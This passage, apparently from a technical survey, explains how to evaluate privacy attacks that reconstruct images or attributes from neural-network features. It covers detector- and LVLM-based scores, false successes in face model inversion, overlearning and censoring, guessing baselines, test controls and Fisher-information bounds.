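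$$\mathrm{ORR}_\tau = \frac{1}{|B_x|}\sum_{(b,c)\in B_x} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{(b',c)\in B_{\hat{x}}} \mathrm{IoU}(b,b') \ge \tau\right].$$

The bracket is 1 if some box with the same label overlaps enough and 0 otherwise. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a reconstructed car has the right size, 100 by 100 pixels, but is 20 pixels too far left, the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. The car counts as recovered at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

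On deep ResNet-50 features of everyday scenes, FIA-Flow recovered 23.6% of objects at the lower threshold. Without its generative refinement, it recovered only 5.7%, although its PSNR was slightly higher. The measure does not count objects that appear only in the reconstruction, and one reconstructed person can count as a match for two people who overlap in the original. It is also limited to the detector's labels, so it can count a car but not its number plate.

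Ren and colleagues' other two scores use a large vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to describe the original and the reconstruction separately. The model then compares the two descriptions, and LVLM-C is the share of image pairs whose objects and scene it rates as consistent. LVLM-PL measures the similarity of the descriptions with BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's embeddings.

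LVLM-PL is hard to interpret because even failed attacks score highly. On the deep ResNet-50 features, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 0.860, which on its own might look like a serious leak, but a classifier recognised none of its pictures. FIA-Flow scored 0.902 on the same features and 0.929 on shallow ones, where the classifier recognised 71% of its pictures.

LVLM-C is easier to read, but its criteria for a leak can be odd. In one example, the original shows people in shirts with Texas A&M and Reliant Energy logos. The description of the reconstruction mentions a running event and coloured shirts but not the logos, which were probably the most identifying detail. The model still judged the pair consistent. It rejected another attack's reconstruction of a sailing ship because the ship's position and the waves differed.

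The score also depends heavily on the choice of judge. FIA-Flow's LVLM-C on the deep features was 18.0% with GPT-4o-mini and 66.2% with Qwen2-VL-72B. Ren and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL recognises fine detail better. Qwen2-VL may instead be more lenient, but it doesn't accept everything. It passed none of the search's pictures, while GPT-4o-mini passed 3.0%. FIA-Flow came first or tied for first with both judges, but some other attacks changed places. The score is therefore useful for comparing attacks under one judge, but an evaluator shouldn't read 18% as the share of images that leak.

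### False successes

A judge can also accept a reconstruction that doesn't look like the target. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) studied this in attacks that recover training images from face classifiers, the setting in which Smith and colleagues tested NegLS. The judge in this setting is usually a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the one under attack.

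The attack can produce an image that the attacked classifier identifies as the target, whether or not the image resembles the target's face. Researchers call an image that is identified as the target without resembling them a Type I adversarial example. Other classifiers often misidentify such images too, especially if they learned the same task from the same data, so the classifier used to evaluate the attack is likely to count them as successes.

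Ho and colleagues checked this by giving the judge reconstructions that did not show the target, along with ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a randomly chosen target. In one test the judge accepted 89.0% of the failed reconstructions and 0.9% of the strangers' photographs. The judge could therefore tell ordinary faces apart but failed on pictures that the search had produced.

They replaced the classifier with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general multimodal model, and used it to compare each reconstruction with real photographs of the target and determine whether they show the same person. For one attack on FaceScrub, the measured success rate fell from 91% to 28%. The classifier had accepted 90% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, and 99% in another set-up.

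The new judge also changed the ranking of defences. The table, based on the supplement by Ho and colleagues, gives the percentage of attacks on one network that succeeded.

| Defence | Classifier as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| TL | 34.2% | 25.1% |
| RoLSS | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| TTS | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| LS | 16.6% | 10.5% |

TL trains only the network's later layers on the private photographs. It appears to prevent 60% of successful attacks when the classifier judges success, but only 13% when Gemini does. Ho and colleagues think TL makes the attacked network less similar to the classifier, so fewer false successes carry over.

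Gemini makes mistakes as well. Four people assessed each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the reconstructions that people matched to the target and 22.9% of those that people rejected. Suppose those rates applied to the attack with a measured success of 28.2%, and let $t$ be the true rate. Then

$$0.282 = 0.952\,t + 0.229\,(1-t),$$

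which gives a true rate of only about 7%. This is a rough estimate, because the error rates clearly vary. In one set-up Gemini accepted just 1.6% of all reconstructions, which could not happen if it wrongly accepted 22.9% of failures everywhere.

In another comparison in the supplement, where people again decided which reconstructions had failed, the false acceptance rate was 15.1% for Gemini and 43.7% for the classifier. Gemini still does clearly better, but the classifier's rate is far below 90%, so the figures that treat Gemini's answers as the truth may exaggerate how often the classifier is wrong.

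Some models refuse the task. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer about 80% of queries on matching pairs, but only about 2% after the researchers removed the wording about identity. Counting refusals as failed attacks would have made almost any system look private.

A decoder trained on pairs of images and features doesn't search for pictures that trigger a classifier, so false successes of this kind are probably rarer for it. Search attacks on released features have the same weakness as the attacks Ho and colleagues studied. Eigenfaces reconstructions brought up the right person at least 80% of the time on Wenger and colleagues' own recognition models, one of which had produced the stolen vectors, but less than 5% of the time on the commercial services. These services also matched many reconstructions to the same wrong person, which suggests that the attack leaves a common pattern in its pictures.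 The safest model for judging reconstructions is one trained on a different task and different data from the network under attack.

### Pictures for viewers and pictures for software

Someone who reconstructs an image may want to look at it or run software on it, and the image can suit one use better than the other. Perera and colleagues treat inversion partly as a service that could let an operator look at a recovered image to check an alert, and let the server analyse it with vision models that the camera's features were not designed for. They scored their images for both uses. LPIPS and FID stood in for human viewers, and one of the software tests used a segmentation model, which outlines objects.

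Giving FIA-Flow 20 steps instead of one on ConvNeXt features improved LPIPS from 0.201 to 0.195 and FID from 6.44 to 5.14, but lowered the segmentation score from 62.7% to 58.2%. With five steps each, the paper's own method did worse than FIA-Flow on LPIPS (0.216 against 0.186) and FID, but slightly better on segmentation (63.5% against 62.3%). These differences are fairly small, and no human viewers took part, but they are still a reason to choose a judge similar to the attacker the camera's owner fears. If the owner worries about automatic tracking, the evaluator should run tracking software on the reconstructions, and if the worry is a curious employee, the evaluator should show the reconstructions to people.

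Neither purpose justifies using a score that ignores the original. FeatInv, another generative attack, had the best MUSIQ rating on all five networks, but MUSIQ rates an image's quality without comparing it to the original. FeatInv's LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference from the original, was about twice that of Perera and colleagues' method, and its ConvNeXt segmentation score was 52.7%, compared with 65.9% for their method. Perplexity likewise ignores the original text. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, classes it as a measure of fluency rather than of recovered private content.

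### Attribute advantage

Software can also infer personal attributes from a reconstructed face. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models split between a device and a server. A classifier identified ten attributes in the reconstructed celebrity faces with an average accuracy above 84%, even at the deepest layer tested. Its accuracy on the original photographs was 94.22%. The seriousness of this result depends on how common the attributes are, because if 80% of the faces lacked each attribute, an attacker could score 80% by always answering no.

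An attacker who wants such a fact can skip the picture and train a classifier on features labelled with the attribute. The evaluator then needs to know how much the features improve on guessing. Write $s$ for the sensitive attribute and $\hat{s}$ for the attacker's prediction from $z$. The simplest measure of advantage is accuracy minus the base rate, the accuracy of always naming the most common value:

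$$\Pr(\hat{s}=s) - \max_a \Pr(s=a).$$

For a yes-or-no attribute, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, use a measure that doesn't depend on how common the attribute is:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr(\hat{s}=1 \mid s=1) - \Pr(\hat{s}=1 \mid s=0)\right| .$$

It is 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the attribute and 1 if they determine it.

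Suppose 5% of patients have diabetes, and an attacker flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. The attacker's accuracy is 89.5%, below the 95% from always answering no, so by the simple measure the features leak nothing. Zhao and colleagues' measure gives an advantage of 0.7. This describes the leak better, because a flagged patient has a 30% chance of having diabetes, six times the rate among all patients.

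### Overlearning and the failure of censoring

A network's features can reveal far more than its task requires. Song and Shmatikov (2019) call this *overlearning* in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained networks on simple tasks and gave an attacker the features from the last fully connected layer. The attacker could also query the encoder and had a labelled dataset half the size of the training set.

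They also tested two kinds of *censoring*, which is training meant to remove an attribute from the features. Adversarial censoring trains the encoder to defeat a simulated attacker, as in the defence that Elazar and Goldberg broke. The other kind adds penalties for information the features carry about the attribute and the input. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Secret | Base rate | No censoring | Adversarial censoring | Information penalty |
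|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Gender from a face (FaceScrub) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of place | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Patient's mortality risk | Age range | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |

A network trained only to tell men from women learned features that could be used to identify the right person out of 500 a third of the time. Gender was nearly unrelated to race or identity in these data, so correlation between the task and the private information can't explain this result.

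The training caused part of the failure. Stronger adversarial censoring increased the leak on UTKFace and on a set of restaurant and business reviews, when it should have reduced it. Song and Shmatikov suspect that the simulated attacker came to dominate the training. Earlier researchers reported better protection from adversarial censoring, but they tested it with logistic regression, a weaker attacker.

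Censored features also contained information that the ordinary attacker did not fully extract. Song and Shmatikov trained their own uncensored network to predict the secret, then learned a map from the censored features to that network's features. Under adversarial censoring, this *de-censoring* raised accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4% and on type of place from 12.6% to 19.7%. On identity it reached about 40%, more than the ordinary attacker got from the uncensored features, so the table probably understates the leak even for features with no defence.

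A further obstacle is that different tasks share features. Networks trained to recognise gender and those trained to recognise race developed very similar early layers. When the researchers censored an early layer at full strength on FaceScrub, accuracy on gender fell by up to 45 percentage points.

Censoring also requires examples of the attribute it is meant to hide. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so the designer had no examples of other races to use for censoring. An attacker could still infer the race of new faces from the features with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as before censoring.

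They conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned information, but the row for scenes is an exception. There, the information penalty reduced the attacker's accuracy to 2.3%, close to the base rate, while task accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%, and de-censoring recovered little. A stronger attacker might have done better, but this result suggests that censoring sometimes works.

### When hiding an attribute must cost accuracy

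Zhao and colleagues proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the answer to the task is more common among people with the attribute than among people without it. Let $d$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of the correct answer in the two groups, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let $\mathrm{Adv}^*$ be the advantage of the best possible attacker. If $\mathrm{Adv}^* \le d^2$, the predictor's error rates in the two groups satisfy

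$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \ge \tfrac12\left(d - \sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}^*}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose a hospital wants to predict who will need a bed, and 80% of people with a certain illness will need one, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the features hide the illness completely, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.14 on the sum of the error rates in the two groups. The actual sum is much higher. With the illness hidden, the predictor must answer yes for the same fraction $q$ of people in both groups, so its error rates are at least $|q-0.8|$ and $|q-0.2|$, which add up to at least 0.6 for any $q$.

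If the answer is equally common in both groups, $d$ is 0 and the theorem requires no loss. In Song and Shmatikov's data on overlearning, a device that sent only its final guess of a person's gender would reveal almost nothing about their race. Song and Shmatikov suggest that a network may be unable to recognise gender without also learning features that reveal race, but this difficulty comes more from how networks learn, and from the decision to send rich features, than from any necessary conflict between recognising gender and hiding race.

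Zhao and colleagues also bound the error of every attacker who knows nothing about the person's attribute beyond the features. If $H$ is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no attribute that remains after seeing the features, in bits, then

$$\Pr(\hat{s}\ne s) \ge \frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)} .$$

For an evenly split attribute that the features hide completely, $H$ is 1 and the bound is 19%, although every attacker would be wrong half the time. A more serious problem is that an evaluator has to estimate $H$. Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss of the best attacker they had trained. On average that loss can't be smaller than $H$ and may be larger, so their figures don't guarantee protection against a better attacker.

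### Where the two tests disagree

*TrustCLIP* objects to judging a defence by attribute classifiers, because a classifier may do badly on features from which a diffusion model can still reconstruct a revealing image. For any single attribute, that would be a sign of a weak classifier. Reconstructing the image and reading the attribute from it is itself an attribute attack, and the best possible classifier on the features does at least as well. If viewers can tell a person's age from the reconstructions while the age classifier does no better than chance, the evaluator should report the viewers' result and improve the classifier.

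More often, the picture reveals something nobody tested for. In one of Song and Shmatikov's experiments, the features of two separately processed faces could be used to predict whether the faces came from the same photograph, with 88.0% accuracy against a base rate of 68.5%. Few designers of a face-recognition system would think to list this as a secret, although it can show who spends time with whom. Someone looking at a reconstructed living room may likewise notice a wheelchair or a religious symbol that nobody had thought to list.

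Features can also resist reconstruction and still expose an attribute. *TrustCLIP* deliberately preserves the general content of a scene, and its accuracy at naming the type of scene stays within 0.5% of the undefended model's. Whoever receives the features can therefore still learn what kind of place the camera is in, so the large DreamSim distance of the reconstructions is irrelevant if that is the information to be kept private.

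*Model Inversion Attacks* recommends reporting several measures because no single one establishes that an inversion has succeeded. For the camera, an evaluator could train classifiers for every attribute the owner has listed, then show reconstructions to people who haven't seen the list and ask what they can tell about the scene. The evaluator can then add anything they often get right to the list of attributes to test.

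## Comparing the result with guessing and checking the test

A score from any of these tests means little unless the evaluator knows how well someone could guess without the features. If the inputs are much alike, even a careless guess comes close. Hwang and colleagues note that on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, an attacker can get a fairly low pixel error or LPIPS just by drawing white squiggles on a black background. Conversely, a bug in the test can make a real leak look like guesswork.

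### The error of the best guess

*Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) reports a typical absolute figure, a root-mean-square error of 0.20 to 0.23 for its attack on features of CIFAR-10 photographs. It concludes that accurate reconstruction is difficult, but whether 0.20 is a large error depends on how far off a guess would be.

Under squared error, the best constant guess is easy to find. Write $\mu = \mathbb{E}[x]$ for the average of the data. For any fixed guess $c$,

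$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-c\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert \mu-c\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every guess, and the second is zero when $c = \mu$. The best guess is therefore the average image, and its error is the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the pixel values. Dividing the attack's error by this figure gives the *error ratio*:

$$\rho(A) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-A(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2} .$$

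A ratio of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a ratio of 1 means the attack did no better than guessing the average image. For the best possible attacker, $1-\rho$ is the share of the variance that the features determine.

Suppose a clinic has four patients, aged 30, 40, 60 and 70. Always answering 50 gives an MSE of 250. An attacker who answers 35, 45, 55 and 65 is off by five years each time, which gives an MSE of 25, so the ratio of the attacker's MSE to the guesser's is 0.1. A second clinic has patients aged 45, 45, 55 and 55. An attacker who is off by five years each time has an MSE of 25, but so does anyone who always answers 50, so the ratio is 1. The same MSE therefore indicates a serious leak in the first clinic but is no evidence of one in the second.

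CIFAR-10 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so filling the whole image with the average colour gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.25. If the errors of 0.20 to 0.23 are on the same scale, the ratios of squared error to variance are roughly 0.64 to 0.84. The attack was poor, but it still seems to have recovered between a sixth and a third of the variance.

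A ratio above 1 doesn't show that the features are safe. An attacker who ignores them and returns a random real photograph has a ratio of 2, by the doubling result in the section on pixel error. For the same reason, a generative attacker who samples correctly has twice the best possible ratio. If that attacker's ratio is 1.2, the best possible ratio is 0.6, so the features determine 40% of the variance.

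The guess should also use everything the attacker knows apart from the features. If a camera always films the same living room, the right baseline is an average frame from that room, which already shows the furniture. An evaluator who used the average of all photographs would wrongly conclude that the features revealed the sofa. For LPIPS or DreamSim, the average image may be a poor guess, so the evaluator can instead use the image in the attacker's data with the lowest average distance to the others. Hwang and colleagues apply a similar comparison to their theoretical bounds and call the measure the ratio to ceiling.

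### What the label gives away

Some MNIST digits remained recognisable in Hwang and colleagues' experiments even when their measure indicated very little leakage. To find out why, they averaged the training images of each digit. The averages for 0, 1 and 7 were surprisingly close to many individual images of those digits. An attacker needs only the label to produce such an average, and specifying one of ten digits takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. This doesn't work on CIFAR-10, because photographs of cats, for example, vary so much that their average doesn't resemble any of them.

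A convincing reconstruction of a digit may therefore come almost entirely from what the attacker knows about digits. It shows that the features reveal more than the label only if it reproduces details of the particular image, such as the slant of one person's 7.

The example also shows a limit on any defence. Features that let a server recognise a digit must contain its label, so they can't hide the digit's rough appearance. Hwang and colleagues suspect that any paper claiming both high accuracy and unrecognisable digits used too weak an attack.

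When features serve a classification task, it is therefore useful to compare the attacker also with someone who knows only the task's answer and makes the best guess from it. Suppose the first clinic's task is to tell whether a patient is over 50. Someone who knows only that would guess 35 for the younger patients and 65 for the older ones, with an MSE of 25. The earlier attacker had the same error, so the one bit that the clinic meant to release could account for the whole improvement over guessing.

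Attacks that try to recover training data can produce the same confusion. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026), a study of compromised open-source components, found that generative attacks on finished models tended to return generic images rather than the training examples.

### Detail that the features never held

A generative attacker can invent more than a typical digit. *PEEL the Layers and Find Yourself* (2025) describes a common form of the attack, which writes the reconstruction as $G(w)$, where $G$ is an image generator and $w$ is a short list of numbers, and searches for

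$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; L_{\text{prior}}(w) + L_{\text{id}}(w) .$$

The first term favours images that look real, and the second favours images that fit what the attacker has observed about the target. If those observations are vague, many images fit them, and the generator fills in the missing details, as with the legible but wrong number plate described earlier. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) points out that no processing of the features can add information about the original, so sharpening the picture afterwards doesn't help.

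A test should still let its attacker use prior knowledge, because real attackers usually know what photographs look like. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) studied the recovery of training images from a network's weights and found that success depended strongly on knowing the range of the data. Shifting the CIFAR images by increasingly large amounts left the attacker with less useful knowledge of that range, and the attack quickly became less effective. When a test allows prior knowledge, the evaluator has to work out which details came from the features.

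Neuroscientists who reconstruct pictures from brain scans have faced this problem because their data are noisy and their generators are powerful. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two such methods on a dataset chosen to avoid overlap between training and test images. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked little like the shapes. An older method without a text-guided generator reproduced the shapes more faithfully.

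Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled each brain measurement separately across the test images, which removed any information about particular pictures. They generated five images for each input and kept the one most similar to the original, as one of the methods' inventors had done. Some of the results were still convincing, because the original had been used to choose the best of the five.

Kamitani and Shirakawa express the problem as a likelihood ratio:

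$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{convincing picture} \mid \text{genuine recovery})}{\Pr(\text{convincing picture} \mid \text{no recovery})} .$$

With illustrative values from their paper, 90% of genuine recoveries look convincing, as do 2% of pictures made without any recovery. A convincing picture then raises the odds of a genuine recovery by a factor of 45. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and shows only the best, the chance of a convincing picture without recovery rises to $1-0.98^{20}$, or 33%, and the factor falls to about 2.7. An evaluator who reports only how often matched reconstructions look convincing omits the rate of convincing pictures without recovery, which is needed to calculate this factor.

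### Finding invented detail

The most direct way to measure the score from guessing is to give the attacker features from a different input and score the result against the original. The evaluator should swap whole sets of features between test inputs and keep everything else the same, including the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. Swapping whole sets keeps the features realistic, whereas shuffling each number separately can produce combinations the attacker has never seen.

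If the swapped features score almost as well as the right ones, the score mainly reflects what the inputs have in common. Swapping only between inputs with the same label is a stricter test. An attacker who returns the average 7 for every 7 will score the same after the swap, while one who has recovered somebody's handwriting will score worse.

Several samples from the same features help to locate the invention within a picture. *Hallucination Index* (2024), on medical imaging, describes hallucinations as structural uncertainty in a generative model's output. If a generator draws a different number plate each time, the features probably don't determine the characters. The reverse doesn't follow, because a generator may draw the same wrong plate every time out of habit. For a generator that samples correctly, two samples $\hat{x}_1$ and $\hat{x}_2$ differ from each other as much as either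 differs from the original:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x}_1-\hat{x}_2\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}_1\rVert^2 .$$

Samples that agree with one another much better than with the original are a sign that the attacker is confidently making things up.

The evaluator can also run the whole attack without features. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the brain scans with random numbers, retrained the part of the system that connects scans to the generator, and scored the resulting pictures. This gave each method its own floor. For a ceiling, they gave the generator the true image's codes instead of codes predicted from the scan. The floors were high because the generators had modelled the data so well, and the ceilings were fairly low. A raw score of 0.6, for example, could therefore be close to a method's floor or its ceiling.

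Mayo and colleagues also compressed the scan data from about 14,000 measurements to 50 numbers. One method kept 75% of its original performance as measured by DreamSim, 95% by CLIP similarity and 100% by SSIM. They concluded that the method used very little of the brain signal. But 50 numbers were still enough to guide a generator to much the same picture, so a defender can't assume that short features protect privacy.

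Tests with human viewers need similar care. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, describes a viewing test for a method called MIRAGE in which each wrong option was a picture the system had made from random brain patterns. Both options therefore had the generator's style, and viewers couldn't pick the right one just because it looked more natural.

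An evaluator can also add a detail to the images that the prior would never supply. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey and benchmark of attacks that rebuild training sets, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on faces, some of which had a black square in the bottom right corner. Two of the attacks they displayed reproduced the square clearly, and these also gave the best reconstructions overall. A trained decoder never reproduced it, even though its own training data included images with the square. For released features, the evaluator could put a small mark at a random place in each test image and check whether the reconstruction has it in the right place. If an attack fails this test with a clearly visible mark, its failure to recover a number plate is poor evidence that the features hide the plate.

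### Improvement over guessing, and how many people it affects

The same comparison should appear in the reported result. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in another *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, such as maps of the pixels that mattered most. They recommend reporting a reconstruction as an improvement over the attacker's prior, or over an attack that sees only the model's prediction. Their general formula is

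$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q),$$

where $M$ is a score for which higher is better, $o$ is the prediction, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is the attacker's other knowledge and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. For released features, $z$ takes the place of $e$. On MNIST, the second term would be the score of the class average.

Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment on recordings of brain waves in which an attacker tried to tell whether a record had been in the training data. Accuracy was 58% without explanations and 77% with them, a difference of 19 percentage points. That difference measures the effect of the explanations only if nothing else changes. They describe another attack that improved partly because of a new way of querying the model, which helped even without explanations.

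For attributes, they advise normalising accuracy by the prior. A simple way is to divide the gain over the base rate by the largest possible gain:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}} .$$

For Song and Shmatikov's uncensored features, the normalised figure is 0.34 for race (62.2% accuracy against a base rate of 42.5%) and 0.33 for identity (33.7% against 1.4%), although the raw accuracies make race look far more exposed. But the attacker named the right person 24 times as often as a guesser would. The normalised figure doesn't show this, so the evaluator should report the base rate as well.

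An average error can also hide who is affected. Suppose an attack recovers 5% of inputs perfectly and returns the average image for the rest. If the recovered inputs are typical, the error ratio is 0.95, which looks harmless even though one person in twenty has lost all protection.

Wen and colleagues therefore report *coverage* beside similarity. They match each reconstruction to the most similar training image, and coverage is the share of training images matched at least once. With $D$ for the training set and $f(\hat{D})$ for the set of matched images,

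$$\alpha = \frac{|f(\hat{D})|}{|D|} .$$

One attack on a face classifier shows why both PSNR and coverage are necessary. As the training set grew from 2,000 to 20,000 images, the attack's PSNR improved from 10.3 to 14.0 dB, but its coverage fell from 54% to 8%. The faces it produced resembled a few training images and revealed little about the others.

Coverage is a loose measure of how many records an attack recovers, because even a poor reconstruction has a nearest match. For another attack on 20,000 faces, coverage was 24% with matches chosen by SSIM and 0.6% with matches chosen by PSNR. With released features, the evaluator can use a stricter measure because they know which original belongs to each reconstruction. They can count the inputs whose error falls below a threshold fixed in advance, or those whose reconstruction is closer to its own original than to any of, say, 999 others.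 A random guess would pass the second test 0.1% of the time.

### Controls for the test itself

If an attack does no better than guessing, the attack may be weak (see the section on building attackers) or the test may be broken. Laboratory scientists use controls to catch broken tests. Here, a *positive control* is a case with a known leak that the test should find, and a *negative control* is a case with no leak, where the test should find nothing.

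*Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) shows what can happen when such checks fail or are missing. It re-examines four sets of experiments in which a client and a server trained a language model together, and two related security claims.

In one set, the test paired the features of each token with the label of the next token. The scores therefore measured how well the features predicted the next token, and didn't support the claim that the features hid the current one. High scores on planted test cases didn't expose the mistake because the labels were shifted there too, so those scores only showed that the features could predict the next token. Giving the attacker the unencoded text might have exposed it, because an attacker who can read the text should recover every current token, and the shifted labels would have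 made a perfect score impossible.

Another set of experiments tested a defence that mixed made-up rows into each batch to hide which ones held real text. Attackers who saw only the features stayed within the preset limit, but the server also receives gradients during training. The made-up rows don't affect the training loss, so their gradients are exactly zero. The server could therefore separate real rows from made-up ones perfectly in all 4,096 frames inspected in each of nine runs. Knowing which rows are real doesn't reveal the words in them, but attackers who used both features and gradients also exceeded the limit for recovering tokens. Clipping the gradients and adding noise removed the measured leak of which rows were real and reduced accuracy slightly.

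A third set covered 19 configurations and required 24 *probes*, small models each meant to recover one kind of information from one channel. Only four probes passed their checks before the test. The results are still usable because those four found leaks in 13 configurations, and the other six configurations failed requirements for usefulness. Repairing the remaining 20 probes could reveal more leaks but couldn't invalidate the ones already found. However, passing all four working probes would not have shown that a configuration was private.

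The fourth set used rebuilt probes with explicit limits on their scores. As a positive control, a probe for the amount of punctuation in a passage had to score at least 0.10 on unprotected data. As a negative control, its score had to stay within 0.02 of zero when the experimenters shuffled the labels.

Politis and Pappas sort each claim into one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
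|---|---|---|
| Breach | A working probe exceeds the limit set in advance | All seven defences in the fourth set leaked information about the next byte, scoring 0.097 to 0.112 against a limit of 0.02 |
| Non-detection | A working attack stays within the limit | The test of features alone in the experiment with made-up rows |
| Undetermined | Controls failed or the test left something out | The privacy of six configurations in the third set |
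| Invalid | A bug means the score measures something else | The shifted labels |
| Out-of-scope | The claim goes beyond the attacker or system tested | Protection against someone tapping the network, claimed for a server that holds the key |

They also class as out-of-scope the use of near-zero estimates of mutual information as proof of a small leak.

The scheme is useful because it has no "private" verdict, and a non-detection applies only to the attack, data and computing budget that the evaluator tried. The scheme works best for one probe at a time. In the fourth set, a rule for combining results labelled three defences undetermined because some punctuation probes were slightly outside the permitted band, even though another probe had already detected a clear leak in all three.

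The study is retrospective and covers the authors' own research programme. They chose the cases after seeing the outcomes and recalculated saved results without training new attackers, so the study can't show how often other researchers make these mistakes. But the mistakes are ordinary, and it would be just as easy to shift a label by accident when pairing video frames with a camera's features.

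### What to report

Alongside the attack's error, an evaluator should give:

- the error of the best guess made without the features, and the ratio of the two;
- the error of someone who knows only the answer to the task;
- the score with features from other inputs, using the same number of attempts and the same selection rule;
- the share of inputs recovered, with the threshold for success;
- the positive and negative controls for each attack;
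- anything a real attacker could observe that the test left out.

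## Bounds on every attacker's error from Fisher information

Good controls show that an attack was working, but someone may still build a stronger one. A proven lower bound on the best-attack error covers every possible function of the features, including decoders nobody has thought of yet. The proof depends on how strongly the features respond to changes in the input and how varied the inputs are, not on any particular attack.

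### How far the features move

Suppose the camera adds noise to its features before sending them, so that $z = f(x) + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. An attacker can hardly distinguish two images whose features differ by much less than the noise. For small changes to the image, the *Jacobian* $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value, gives that difference. The *Fisher information matrix* compares it with the noise:

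$$I(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\nabla_x \log p(z\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(z\mid x)^{\top}\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}J(x)^{\top}J(x) .$$

The middle expression is the general definition, and the right-hand side is its value for Gaussian noise.

Suppose the input is a single number, and the encoder triples it and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Fisher information is then $3^2/0.1^2 = 900$. An attacker who divides the feature by three has an average squared error of $(0.1/3)^2 = 1/900$. The Cramér–Rao inequality implies that no *unbiased* attacker can achieve a lower one. An attacker is unbiased if, for every input, their reconstructions average to the true value over the noise.

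For an input with $d$ values, the inequality gives

$$\tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac1d\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(I(x)^{-1}\right) \;\ge\; \frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}(I(x))} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{dFIL}(x)},$$

where the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The quantity $\mathrm{dFIL}(x) = \operatorname{Tr}(I(x))/d$, *diagonal Fisher information leakage*, is the average Fisher information per input value.

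Privacy researchers had already used Fisher information for other purposes, such as protecting data from smart electricity meters, as Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten note in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (2021). To measure what a trained model reveals about its training data, Hannun and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, derived the bound with the trace. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, then applied it to split inference. A designer can choose a target dFIL and solve for the noise:

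$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(J(x)^{\top}J(x))}{d\cdot\mathrm{dFIL}}} .$$

Hannun and colleagues point out that Fisher information from separate releases adds up. If the camera encodes the same picture nine times with fresh noise, the attacker has nine times the information, because averaging the features removes much of the noise. A noise level chosen for one frame may therefore be far too low for a camera pointed at a still scene.

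### Attackers who know what to expect

Real attackers are almost never unbiased. If the input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder adds noise with variance 4, then the Fisher information is 1/4 and the bound for unbiased attackers is 4. An attacker who ignores the feature and always guesses 0 has an error of only 1, and one who guesses the feature divided by five has an error of 0.8.

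Maeng and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2022. An attacker who knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 can keep the squared error below 1, however small the dFIL. They still recommended dFIL as a practical measure, because inputs that are harder for unbiased attackers to reconstruct should be harder for everyone, and their experiments showed a strong correlation. That makes dFIL a reasonable way to set the amount of noise, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum error for every attacker. *InfoDecom* (2025), a defence for split inference, omits the condition that the attacker is unbiased when it introduces dFIL as a baseline and gives $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ as a bound on the attacker's error.

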